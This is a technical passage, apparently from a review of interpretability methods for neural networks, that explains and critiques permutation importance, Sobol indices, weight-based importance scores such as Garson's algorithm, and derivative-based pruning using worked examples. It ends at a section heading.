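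Suppose a and b were always equal in the data, so that only (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) occurred. The example network's outputs at these points are −0.23, 0 and 0.23. Shuffling a can create the point (0, 1), where the output is 1.52. The permutation score of a is 0.37, ten times the variance of the outputs on the real cases. A network that computed 0.23b would fit those cases equally well, but its score for a would be 0.

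Hooker and Mentch measured the problem on simulated data with ten inputs between 0 and 1:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise.

The sixth input had no effect on the output. Random forests, linear regressions and networks with 20 hidden units were trained on 2,000 cases. When all inputs were independent, permutation ranked them correctly for every model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the permutation scores for the networks and forests put these two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. The scores for linear regression kept the correct order. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong, even with 5,000 cases.

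To find the cause, they trained 100 networks on data in which y was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but strongly correlated with x₁. The networks' predictions differed much more from one another in regions without data than near the data. Shuffling one of the correlated inputs creates points in those regions, so the differences there can inflate the score of an irrelevant input.

But when Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test, their networks' permutation scores at a correlation of 0.9 stayed close to those for independent inputs. Only the random forests gave x₁ and x₂ inflated scores. The networks' error on new data was about as low as the noise allowed, so they had probably learned something very close to the linear formula, which is also correct outside the data. Kemp and colleagues' success with collinear inputs is further evidence that correlation does not always spoil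 permutation scores for networks. Whether it does depends on how the network behaves away from its training data, which ordinary test accuracy does not measure.

A surprisingly large score can also describe the model correctly. In *Permutation Feature Importance for Correlated Variables*, Ableidinger (2025) simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.7 and an outcome with a variance of 1. The first input had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and the second had none. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, gave permutation scores of 1.93 and 0.94. Ableidinger considers such scores overestimates and advises against the method whenever inputs are correlated.

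But the best linear model for these data has weights of 0.98 and −0.69, because the second input helps cancel the part of the first that is unrelated to the outcome. For inputs with a variance of 1, a linear model's permutation score is twice the squared weight, here 1.92 and 0.94. The scores therefore accurately measure how much the model relies on each input. They are misleading only if read as measures of how strongly each input is correlated with the outcome.

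### Shuffling within realistic limits

One remedy is conditional permutation, which gives an input only values that are plausible given the others. Borgonovo and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Convert every input to a normal score, so that its values follow a bell curve but keep their order.
2. Predict the chosen input's score from the scores of the other inputs.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions.
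4. Convert the results back to the original scale, and run the network on them.

They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the inputs depend on one another as correlated normal variables do. Real data may not meet this condition. The ten-input test met it by design, and the scores for networks and linear models nearly matched the true values.

With a correlation of 0.9, the true conditional score for x₁ falls from 0.17 to 0.03, although its coefficient is still 1, because x₁ varies little once x₂ is known. An ordinary shuffle measures how much the model relies on an input, while a conditional one measures how much the input contributes beyond what the others already provide. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore both get low conditional scores even when the network would fail without the pair.

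Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend testing correlated inputs jointly as well. In their formula, shuffling x₁ and x₂ together, keeping each pair of values intact, would give a score of about 0.63, compared with 0.375 for x₁₀, the strongest single input. They also recommend dropping or shuffling an input and training a new model. This avoids extrapolation, but it requires a training run for every input, and it measures what a model can learn from the data without that input, which may differ from how the original network uses the input.

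On real data, the two kinds of shuffle can give very different scores. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted several models to house values around Boston, which had a variance of 84. For a regression with interaction terms, the score of one input, a measure of land zoning, was about 220 with an ordinary shuffle and 0.72 with the conditional one. The choice of shuffle had less effect on a network with two hidden layers of seven units. Both shuffles ranked access to highways and the property tax rate highest, but the ordinary shuffle gave highway access a score about four times as high as the conditional one did. It would be reasonable to run both and to distrust any score that is much lower with the conditional shuffle.

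### From eight inputs to 3,072

In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) changed the inputs of a small medical network and two much larger image classifiers by finite amounts. The medical network had ten hidden units and was trained on 500 cases to predict from eight measurements whether a patient had diabetes. It was right for 82.5% of 200 test cases.

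They estimated its Sobol indices with sample sizes from 128 to 65,536 points. Even for such a small network, they needed a large sample to separate the confidence intervals of different inputs. Glucose, body mass index and age had the highest first-order indices. Blood pressure and insulin had a large influence on the first hidden layer but much less on the output.

They then retrained the network on only four inputs at a time. It reached about 80% accuracy with glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, and about 69% with the other four. The first result supports the ranking, because a difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily arise by chance in 200 cases. About 65% of the patients in the full dataset did not have diabetes, so a program that always answered "no" would do nearly as well as the network with the other four inputs.

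Some inputs in the data are correlated, which Miao and Matveev do not discuss. Sobol's method samples age and number of pregnancies independently, so the sample includes 21-year-olds with more than ten pregnancies. The sampling also treats the data's zeros for insulin and skin thickness as ordinary values, although they are almost certainly missing measurements. Retraining avoids the impossible combinations, so it is better evidence for the choice of inputs than the indices are.

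The image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, process pictures of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 inputs. Miao and Matveev consider Sobol indices practically impossible to compute at this size. With 65,536 sample points, the usual scheme would take about 200 million runs. It would also choose the 3,072 colour values independently, which produces random static, and a network's behaviour on static is a poor guide to its behaviour on photographs.

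Miao and Matveev added a small amount to one colour value at a time and recorded the change in the length of the output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at successive stages of the network. Occlusion works on the same principle but covers a whole patch of the picture. On pictures of airplanes, the first stage of VGG-16 reacted differently to red, green and blue, while at the fourth stage the maps of these changes looked alike for all three colours. Miao and Matveev infer that the early layers handle colour and the later ones shape and texture. The changes also shrank with depth, from a scale of 1 in the first stage to 0.01 in the fifth. In ResNet-18 they fell from a scale of 10 in the first of four stages to 1 in the second, and stayed there. Miao and Matveev attribute the preserved sensitivity of the deeper stages to the network's residual connections, which add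 a block's input to its output.

Their measure makes these comparisons uncertain. If a vector changes direction but not length, as from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the measured sensitivity is zero, even though both components have changed. The length also depends on the number of units in a stage and the typical size of their outputs, so a change of 0.01 in one stage may matter more than a change of 1 in another. Dividing the length of the difference between the two vectors by the length of the original would have avoided both problems.

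Miao and Matveev acknowledge that the maps support few firm conclusions. They then use activation maximisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. For VGG-16, this produced outlines resembling airplane wings, deer antlers and cat ears.

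## Network diagrams and importance scores read from the weights

Reading a network's trained weights directly, without any data, is faster than running the network again for every changed input. This approach suits small networks, and ecologists were among its main users. *Non-linear dimensionality reduction of signaling networks* treats it as separate from sensitivity analysis because it involves changing nothing and measuring no effect. The main question about these methods is whether the weights alone are enough to predict the effect of a change.

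### Drawing the weights

Özesmi and Özesmi (1999), in *An artificial neural network approach to spatial habitat modelling with interspecific interaction*, used networks to model where marsh birds nest in two wetlands on Lake Erie. To see what the networks had learned, they drew neural interpretation diagrams:

1. Draw a circle for every unit, with the inputs on one side, the output on the other and the hidden units between them.
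2. Draw a line for every connection, with a thickness proportional to the size of its weight.
3. Make the line black if the weight is positive and grey if it is negative.

NeuralNetTools, the R package that also produces Lek's profiles, draws these diagrams with the same colours by default. According to its manual, Beck's *Visualization and Analysis Tools for Neural Networks*, it can also add the biases and show pruned connections as dashed lines.

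Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, explain how to read the signs of the weights along a path from an input through a hidden unit to the output. If both weights have the same sign, the input excites the output, meaning that raising the input raises the output. If the signs differ, the input inhibits the output. Two negative weights excite the output because raising the input lowers the hidden unit's activation, which in turn raises the output. This rule is reliable for a single path because an S-shaped activation function rises everywhere, so it never reverses the sign.

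Kingston and colleagues have another rule for interactions: two inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs.

### Reading a diagram of blackbird nests

Özesmi, Tan and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Artificial Neural Network Models in Ecological Applications*, give a worked reading. Their network had five inputs and four hidden units. It predicted whether a red-winged blackbird nest at Clarkes Pond, a marsh in Connecticut, would produce at least one fledgling. They numbered the hidden units 6 to 9 and interpreted them as follows:

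| Hidden unit | Effect on breeding success |
|---|---|
| 6 | Higher if the vegetation is not durable but the nest is high and the water deep |
| 7 | Lower if open water is far away, the nest is high and the water shallow |
| 8 | Higher if the vegetation is durable and open water is far away |
| 9 | Lower if the vegetation is durable, the nest high, open water far away and the water deep, unless the edge of the marsh is also far away |

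A hidden unit only adds up its weighted inputs, so these are not logical rules. In unit 6, very deep water can compensate for a low nest, so the conditions in the first row do not all have to hold.

The table also doesn't show an input's overall effect. A high nest raises predicted success through unit 6 and lowers it through units 7 and 9. To find out which effect was larger, Özesmi and colleagues had to run the network with different nest heights while holding the other inputs at their averages. Predicted success generally fell as the nest got higher.

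Readers may learn little about blackbirds from the diagram even if they read it correctly. The researchers measured accuracy by the c-index, the probability that the network gives a successful nest a higher score than an unsuccessful one, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The network scored 0.75 on its training data, but 0.47 and 0.53 in two years of data from a marsh about 15 km away. Predators took almost half the nests at Clarkes Pond and less than a fifth at the other marsh, so the network may have learned patterns specific to one pond.

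### The diagram of the example network

The example network, y = tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b), has six lines. The two from a are black and twice as thick as the others. The line from b to hidden unit 1 is black, and the line from b to hidden unit 2 is grey. Hidden unit 1 has a black line to the output, and hidden unit 2 has a grey one. Multiplying the weights along each path gives:

| Path | Product of the weights |
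|---|---|
| a → hidden unit 1 → y | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| a → hidden unit 2 → y | 2 × (−1) = −2 |
| b → hidden unit 1 → y | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| b → hidden unit 2 → y | (−1) × (−1) = 1 |

A reader would probably conclude from the thick lines that a is the more important input. The signs show that b raises the output along both paths, and the output does increase with b at every point. Input a raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through the other, so its overall direction is unclear.

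The direction of a's effect depends on where the two hidden units are on their curves. Raising a lowers the output if a and b have the same sign, and raises it if they have opposite signs. When b is 0, a has no effect because the two units cancel. This follows from the formula, but it is hard to see from six lines of different thickness.

### Opposite signs are a poor test for interaction

By Kingston and colleagues' rule, a and b interact in hidden unit 2, where their weights are 2 and −1, but not in hidden unit 1, where both weights are positive. We can check this with a second derivative. An interaction means that the slope with respect to a changes as b changes, and the rate of that change is

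∂²y/∂a∂b = Σⱼ vⱼ f″(sⱼ) wⱼₐ wⱼᵦ,

where f″ is the curvature of the activation function. At (0.5, 1), hidden unit 2 receives 0, where tanh has no curvature, so it contributes nothing. The whole interaction, −0.27, comes from hidden unit 1, the one without opposite signs.

Inputs interact in a hidden unit because its activation function is curved. If input a alone pushes the unit close to its maximum, adding input b changes the unit's output little, whatever the signs of their weights. If the unit stays in the nearly straight middle of the curve, the inputs hardly interact, even when their weights have opposite signs.

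The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice in recording the data. Suppose someone recorded b with its sign reversed, as a depth below the surface instead of a height above it. The weights from b would change sign to compensate, so the network would make the same predictions, but the interaction would then appear under the rule in hidden unit 1 instead of hidden unit 2.

### Garson's algorithm

A diagram leaves the reader to judge the thickness of many lines, so several researchers condensed the weights into one number per input. G. David Garson published the best-known such score in 1991. Kingston and colleagues calculate it as follows, with wⱼᵢ as the weight from input i to hidden unit j and vⱼ as the weight from there to the output:

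1. For every path, take the absolute product |wⱼᵢ vⱼ|.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each input's product by the sum for all inputs. This gives the input's share of that unit.
3. Add up each input's shares over the hidden units.
4. Divide by the total for all inputs, so that the scores add up to 100%.

As a formula, with H hidden units,

Garsonᵢ = (1/H) Σⱼ ( |wⱼᵢ vⱼ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ vⱼ| ).

Input a has a share of 2/3 in both hidden units of the example network and input b has 1/3, so a scores 67% and b 33%. The permutation scores from the previous section are 0.49 for a and 1.08 for b, or 31% and 69% of their total, which is almost the reverse.

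This version has an odd property. The weight vⱼ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

|wⱼᵢ vⱼ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ vⱼ| = |wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ|.

*Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* presents this as a simplification but does not mention that the output weights have disappeared. A hidden unit therefore counts fully even if it has no effect on the output. In a network with several outputs, each input would get the same score for every output.

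Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the example network, which adds the term 0.001 tanh(10b) to the output. No prediction changes by more than 0.001. But only b feeds the new unit, so b gets the unit's whole share, and its score rises from 33% to 56%, above a's.

Another version of the formula keeps the output weights by multiplying each unit's shares by |vⱼ| before adding them up. With this version, the third unit changes the scores by less than 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who reports a Garson score should therefore say which formula produced it.

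In both versions, an input's paths cannot cancel one another, because absolute values are never negative. This may be why, in Sysoev and colleagues' comparison, Garson's algorithm rated the fourth input far higher than the Sobol indices did.

Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan, in *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend a simpler score that also leaves out the output weights. They add up the squares of an input's weights into the hidden layer and divide by the total for all inputs. They call this score "relevance", but it is unrelated to the relevance in skeletonization. In the example network, input a scores 80% and input b scores 20%.

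The blackbird study used this score to compare the Clarkes Pond network with one trained on nests at Lake Erie. Distance to open water and vegetation durability were among the top four inputs of both networks, and the researchers took this as agreement. But the networks had only five and six inputs. If nest height and the height of the surrounding stems count as the same input, as they did when the researchers tested each network on the other's data, any two rankings of these inputs must share at least two of their top four.

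### The connection-weight score

Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "black box"*, used a score that keeps the signs. It adds up the products along all paths from an input to the output:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ wⱼᵢ.

In the example network, a scores 2 − 2 = 0 and b scores 1 + 1 = 2. Garson's algorithm ranked a first because it treated the two paths from a as adding up, but they cancel in the connection-weight score. This score falls when an input's paths have opposite effects. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested both methods on simulated data in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* and favoured the connection-weight score.

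The score is the input sensitivity, Σⱼ vⱼ f′(sⱼ) wⱼᵢ, without the slope f′(sⱼ). For tanh, this slope is 1 at the centre of the curve and smaller everywhere else. The connection-weight score is therefore the gradient at a point where every hidden unit receives 0. In the example network this happens at (0, 0), where the sensitivities are indeed 0 and 2. (The slope of the logistic curve at its centre is ¼, so with logistic units the score is four times the gradient there.)

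R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* describes how NeuralNetTools extends the score to networks with several hidden layers by following every path from input to output. The sum over all paths is the matrix product W₃W₂W₁, which is again the Jacobian without the slope matrices D₁, D₂ and D₃.

The score can be badly wrong away from the centre. At (0.5, 1), the sensitivities are −1.86 for a and 1.07 for b, so a has the larger effect, although its score is 0. The two paths from a cancel only when both hidden units have the same slope, and here the slopes are 0.071 and 1. Dropping a because of its score would remove an input involved in 46% of the output's variance.

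Since f′ is between 0 and 1, the sum of an input's absolute products is an upper limit on the slope for that input at any point. This limit is 4 for a and 2 for b. Garson's 67% and 33% have the same ratio, but only because the two hidden units happen to have equally large weights. The network never gets close to the limit for a, because that would require f′ to have opposite signs at the two hidden units.

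When an input's paths oppose each other, the connection-weight score cancels them as they would cancel at the centre, while Garson's algorithm doesn't cancel them at all. How much they actually cancel varies from one data point to the next, and the weights alone don't determine where the data lie.

### Biases can switch off a hidden unit

Both scores also leave out the biases, although these determine where a hidden unit is on its curve. The NeuralNetTools manual contains an example that illustrates the problem, apparently by accident. It applies both scores to a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

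| | Bias | Weight from input 1 | Weight from input 2 | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 13.12 | 1.49 | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.81 |

From these weights, the cancelling version of Garson's formula gives input 1 a score of 72% and input 2 28%. The connection-weight scores are −0.93 and −0.21, a ratio of more than four to one. Both methods rank input 1 first mainly because of its weight of 1.49 into hidden unit 1.

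But hidden unit 1 has a bias of 13.12. If the units are logistic and both inputs stay between −3 and 3, a typical range for standardised data, this unit's total input is always above 8. Its slope is then below 0.0003, and its output is practically constant. Hidden unit 2 produces nearly all the variation in the network's output, and its weights from the two inputs are similar. At (0, 0), the output's sensitivities to inputs 1 and 2 are −0.038 and −0.032, so input 1 matters only about a fifth more than input 2.

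This is one of the cases Mozer and Smolensky warned about, where a unit has large weights but does no more than a bias would. A diagram that includes the biases would hint at this with one very thick line. If the drawing scaled line widths to the largest value, all the other lines would look thin.

Some networks have connections that run directly from the inputs to the output. Beck also points out that the package's Garson function removes these before calculating the score. The connection-weight function can include them by adding each direct weight to the input's sum, but the documentation advises caution because the original method didn't cover this case.

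Both scores remain in use despite these problems. *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)* used Garson's algorithm to rank the expression of five genes, and *Artificial Neural Network and Response Surface-Based Combined Approach* used connection weights in a model of Thai basil's oil content. Both studies also plotted partial dependence, which reduces the risk of relying on the weights alone.

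### Comparing the weights with weights learned from shuffled data

Training gives every connection some weight, even if the input is irrelevant. Olden and Jackson proposed a randomization test to decide which weights are larger than chance would produce, with fish in lakes as their example. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the real data. Record the product of weights for every path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, and the sum of these products for each input.
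2. Shuffle the response among the cases. In a study of fish, each lake would keep its own habitat measurements but receive another lake's fish.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record the same quantities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The results form a null distribution for each product and each sum, which shows the values to expect when the inputs have no relation to the response.
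5. Compare each value from the real network with its null distribution. If it is more extreme than, say, 95% of the shuffled values, count it as significant.
6. Remove the connections that aren't significant, and draw the diagram again with those that remain.

This test shuffles the response and trains a new network each time, so it requires hundreds or thousands of training runs. Permutation importance instead shuffles an input and reuses the trained network.

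Kingston and colleagues tried a variant on a simulated time series, a stand-in for river flow:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise.

The network started with five hidden units and took the previous 15 values as inputs, although only three affected the next value. After each round of the test, the procedure removed the insignificant inputs and hidden units and retrained the network. With both training methods, back-propagation and a global search that starts from many random points, the procedure kept exactly the three correct inputs and removed all the hidden units, leaving a linear model with nearly the right coefficients. This took seven rounds with back-propagation and four with the global search.

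They also compared this final network with one from an earlier round:

| Input | True coefficient | Score with 3 inputs, no hidden units | Score with 15 inputs, 2 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ₋₁ | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| xₜ₋₄ | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| xₜ₋₉ | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| xₜ₋₁₂ | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| xₜ₋₁₃ | 0 | not included | 3.530 |
| Root mean squared error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

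The larger network had a slightly lower error, but its two highest importance scores were for irrelevant inputs. Kingston and colleagues concluded that it had learned the wrong relationship, and that one could not tell this from the error alone.

A different explanation seems more likely to me to be right in part: the scores themselves were wrong.

 

The plotted predictions of the two networks almost coincided. If the larger network had responded to xₜ₋₁₂ and xₜ₋₁₃ with slopes of about 3.5, its predictions would have been far from those of a network without these inputs. Its hidden units were probably operating away from the centre of their curves, where the connection-weight score overstates the slope.

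The test has two weaknesses. Shuffling the response makes all the inputs irrelevant at once, but analysts usually want to know whether one input is irrelevant while others matter. The null distribution also depends on the length of training. If training on the shuffled data stops early, the weights stay small, and almost any weight from a network trained on the real data looks significant. Training long enough to fit the noise may produce large weights.

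Testing many connections also produces false positives. With 15 inputs and five hidden units there are 75 paths, and about four would pass a 95% threshold by chance. Paths are also hard to match across networks, because hidden unit 1 in one network may not do the same job as hidden unit 1 in the next. Starting every run from the same initial weights helps but doesn't guarantee a match.

In the example network, the outcome would depend on which quantity one tests. The individual products for a, 2 and −2, might well be significant, but their sum is 0, so it could never be significant. Kingston and colleagues' variant tests the sum, so it would remove a. Setting a to 0 without retraining gives a mean squared error of 0.74 over the nine points, which is worse than the 0.54 from always predicting 0. Even the best possible model using b alone would have an error of 0.25.

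### Too many lines, and too many equivalent drawings

A network with n inputs, h hidden units and m outputs has h × (n + m) connections, not counting biases. The Clarkes Pond network had 4 × (5 + 1) = 24 connections. Özesmi and colleagues also trained a version with 20 hidden units, which had 120 connections and a higher c-index on the training data (0.79, compared with 0.75).

They chose the smaller network partly because they had only about 300 cases and wanted roughly ten per weight, and partly because its response curves made more sense given what was known about the birds. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it makes the curves' agreement with earlier studies weaker evidence that the network learned something real.

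In their methodological review, Özesmi and colleagues consider diagrams with 20 or more variables too complicated to provide any insight. Removing insignificant connections raises this limit only slightly. The diagram of a network with 3,072 inputs (like the image classifiers in the previous section) and one layer of 100 hidden units would have more than 300,000 lines, and removing 99% of them would still leave over 3,000.

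Even a small network has many equivalent diagrams. Since tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), reversing the signs of a hidden unit's bias and of every weight into and out of the unit leaves the output unchanged. In the example network, hidden unit 2 could have weights of −2 and 1 from the inputs and 1 to the output. Three of its lines would change colour, but its two input weights would still have opposite signs and the network would compute the same function. Swapping the positions of the hidden units also gives an equivalent diagram.

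With h hidden units, this gives 2ʰ × h! drawings of the same function. The Clarkes Pond network, whose hidden units had a similarly symmetric curve, has 384. The product of the weights along each path is the same in every drawing, so people comparing diagrams should compare these products rather than the colours of single lines.

Retraining can also produce networks that differ in more than how they are drawn. Özesmi and colleagues train every configuration at least five times from random starting weights, because accuracy varies with those weights. It would be sensible to do the same for diagrams and to trust only the paths that reappear in most of the trained networks.

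### Drawing activity instead of weights

A grey line marks a negative weight, which lowers the receiving unit's activity only if the sending unit's output is positive. If that output is negative, as it can be with tanh, the contribution is positive.

*NeuroVis* (Srisuchinnawong, Homchanthanakul and Manoonpong, 2021) addressed this with a program for watching the networks that control robots. Line thickness still shows the size of the weight, but colour shows the weight multiplied by the sending unit's current output. Green means a positive contribution, red a negative one and grey almost none. The colours change as the robot moves, and a yellow outline marks weights that are changing through learning. Attribution graphs, a recent way of tracing a language model's computation, likewise describe one input at a time.

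Such a drawing shows what each unit contributes at the current input, which can differ greatly from how sensitive the output is to that unit. At (0.5, 1), hidden unit 2 of the example network is at the steepest point of its curve and accounts for −2 of the output's sensitivity to a, while hidden unit 1 adds only 0.14. But unit 2 gives 0 at this input, so its line to the output would be grey, and a viewer might conclude that the unit doesn't matter.

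### Drawings of architecture

Most network diagrams in research papers show the architecture, meaning which components a system has and how data pass between them. The designer fixes these before training, so retraining the network does not change the diagram. A neural interpretation diagram instead shows the learned weights, so it changes with every training run. Both kinds use circles and lines, but a line in an architecture diagram usually means only that data flow from one component to another.

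Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2025), in *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams*, studied architecture diagrams through interviews, card sorting and feedback on published examples. They found few conventions. Diagram authors drew even basic elements such as vectors in different ways, sometimes within the same diagram, and readers were unsure whether precise details meant anything.

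Marshall and colleagues used these results to derive guidelines, which ten AI researchers then applied to their own diagrams. The team reports that the guidelines were easy to use and useful. It also found that papers from a 2017 conference on language processing received more citations if their diagrams followed the guidelines. The diagrams may not be the cause, since careful authors may produce both better diagrams and better research.

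The findings don't directly apply to drawings of learned weights, but the confusion they revealed is a good reason to explain the thickness and colour of lines in a caption. Marshall and colleagues also describe an earlier evaluation in which the developers of Net2Vis, a program that draws image-processing networks, asked ten researchers questions with definite answers, such as how many layers of a certain type a network had. A similar test for a neural interpretation diagram could ask readers whether the output rises or falls when a given input increases, and compare their answers with the network's actual response.

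## Removing units, inputs and connections by first derivatives

Unlike scores computed from the weights alone, derivatives computed on the training data depend on where each hidden unit is on its activation curve. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky used these derivatives to decide which units to delete, and called the method skeletonization. Later researchers applied nearly the same calculation to single connections and to the filters of image networks.

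### A gate on every unit

The relevance of a unit is the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To estimate this without removing anything, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate αᵢ on the output of each unit i. Leaving out the bias, a unit j in the next layer then computes

hⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ hᵢ).

With αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and with αᵢ = 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network. The relevance ρᵢ is the difference in error between these two settings, which they approximated by a slope:

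ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, taken at αᵢ = 1.

The approximation would be exact if the error changed linearly as the gate closed. The gates always stay at 1, so the network doesn't need to include them, and back-propagation gives the derivatives for all units at once.

These derivatives fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky used a running average. Each new estimate was 0.8 times the old estimate plus 0.2 times the latest value, which means that the last three values made up about half of it. They then pruned as follows:

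1. Train the network until every output is within a set margin of its target.
2. Estimate the relevance of each unit.
3. Remove the unit with the lowest estimate.
4. Retrain, and repeat a number of times fixed in advance.

They had no rule for when to stop, but suggested that a large jump in the lowest relevance might be a sign that further trimming would do damage.

### Relevance compared with weights

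In their cue-salience experiment, a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output learned ten patterns. Input A always matched the target, so the network needed no other input, but B and C were also correlated with the target. The weights and relevance estimates are averages over 100 training runs:

| Input | Correlation with the target | Weight to the hidden unit | Estimated relevance |
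|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.15 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.23 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, while the relevance estimates correctly single out A. Mozer and Smolensky also computed A's actual relevance as 5.36, more than ten times the estimate.

The rule-plus-exception experiment tested hidden units. The output had to be on if inputs A and B were both on (the rule), or if all four inputs were off (the exception). The rule alone gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 input patterns. After training, one hidden unit responded to the rule and the other to the exception. Average relevance over 100 runs was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

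Mozer and Smolensky trained the network on squared errors but calculated these relevance values from absolute errors, |d − y|. When they calculated relevance from squared errors too, the order reversed, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit.

The network learns the exception last, so the exception still has a larger error than the other patterns when training stops. Suppose its error is five times theirs. When an S-shaped output unit is close to its limits, a pattern's contribution to the relevance is roughly proportional to its error with absolute errors, and to the square of its error with squared errors. The exception then counts as much as five ordinary patterns with absolute errors, but as much as 25 with squared errors, which outweighs the other fifteen.

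Starting with spare units and trimming them also made training more reliable. On a task in which two control inputs select one of four data inputs, networks with four hidden units failed to learn in 17% of runs. Networks that started with eight hidden units and ended with four never failed, and needed slightly less training in total. On random patterns, trimming from six hidden units to two cut the average failure rate from 17% to 8.3%, but it raised the rate from 38% to 55% on one of the ten pattern sets. Both experiments measured success only on the training patterns, so they don't show whether trimming improves predictions for new data.

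### Why relevance vanishes as the network improves

The reversal in the rule-plus-exception experiment has a deeper cause. Closing a gate slightly has the same effect as shrinking all the unit's outgoing weights by the same proportion, so the chain rule gives

∂E/∂αᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ.

Each term is an outgoing weight times the gradient of the error with respect to that weight. At an exact minimum of E these gradients are all zero, so every hidden unit has an estimated relevance of zero, even if removing it would greatly increase the error.

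The example network, y = tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b), is at such a minimum if its own outputs are used as the correct answers. The estimate from squared errors is 0 for both hidden units. But removing either one raises the mean squared error over the nine points from 0 to 0.68, which is worse than always predicting 0.

The three-unit chain from the first section shows how the estimate fails as training approaches the minimum. Its hidden unit gives 0.462, the correct answer is 1.5, and v is the weight to the output:

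| v | Output | Estimate, squared error | Actual relevance, squared error | Estimate, absolute error | Actual relevance, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.924 | 0.532 | 0.959 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| 3.2 | 1.479 | 0.031 | 1.125 | 1.479 | 1.479 |
| 3.3 | 1.525 | −0.038 | 1.125 | −1.525 | 1.475 |

With squared error, the estimate falls almost to zero just as the unit becomes most useful. Absolute error avoids this because its slope is 1 or −1 however small the error is. Its estimate is exactly right in the first two rows. But in the last row the output overshoots its target by 0.025 and the estimate has the wrong sign, so skeletonization would remove this unit first.

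In Mozer and Smolensky's experiments, the targets were −1 and 1, the limits of the output unit's range, so the output could not overshoot. A network that predicts temperatures will overshoot in about half the cases, so the positive and negative slopes will partly cancel. Absolute errors help only because the network was trained on a different error. At a smooth minimum of the absolute error, the estimates would again be zero.

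Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that training often stops before the gradient vanishes. They also report a study by Segee and Carter in which a unit's relevance predicted well how much the error rose after deleting the unit's largest weight. So first-order estimates can be useful, but they depend partly on how far training has gone. Le Cun and colleagues instead assumed that training had reached a minimum, dropped the first-order term and used second derivatives.

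### Adding up sensitivities during training

Karnin (1990), in *A simple procedure for pruning back-propagation trained neural networks*, avoided relying on the final gradient by recording each weight's changes throughout training. The calculation has three parts:

1. Gradient descent changes a weight by Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η is the learning rate. To first order, this step lowers the error by (Δw)²/η.
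2. Adding up these amounts over all training steps gives the fall in error credited to the weight's move from its initial value w₀ to its final value w₁.
3. Deleting the weight would move it from w₁ to 0 instead of back to w₀, so one rescales the sum by the ratio of these distances.

The estimated sensitivity is therefore

S = [Σ (Δw)²/η] × w₁ / (w₁ − w₀).

Suppose a weight grew from 0.1 to 0.5 during training, and its updates lowered the error by 0.20. Its sensitivity is 0.20 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.25. After training, one deletes the weights with the lowest sensitivity. The method needs almost no extra computation, but it relies on records kept during training, so it can't be applied to a network that was trained without them.

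The rescaling is the weak part. If the weight had started at 0.45, the factor would be 10 instead of 1.25. If it had started at 0.6 and shrunk to 0.5, the factor would be −5, which assumes that moving the weight further towards zero would keep reducing the error. But the weight may have stopped at 0.5 because any smaller value would have raised the error. The other weights also change during training, whereas deletion changes one weight and leaves the rest at their final values.

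Thimm and Fiesler, in *Pruning of Neural Networks*, found that some weights finished training at exactly their initial values, which makes the denominator zero, so they set the sensitivity to zero in those cases. They compared five pruning criteria that need little computation, on networks that take products of inputs as additional inputs. Karnin's method and skeletonization did surprisingly badly. Removing the smallest weights worked better, as did removing the connections whose contribution varied least across the data.

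The comparison may have favoured the two simpler methods. When Thimm and Fiesler used either of these methods to delete a connection, they added its average contribution to the receiving unit's bias, but they describe no such correction for the other two methods. They also pruned only after the network had met its training target, when gradients tend to be small. An earlier study by their colleague Beuchat had found that Karnin's procedure worked best for multilayer perceptrons.

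### Deleting inputs

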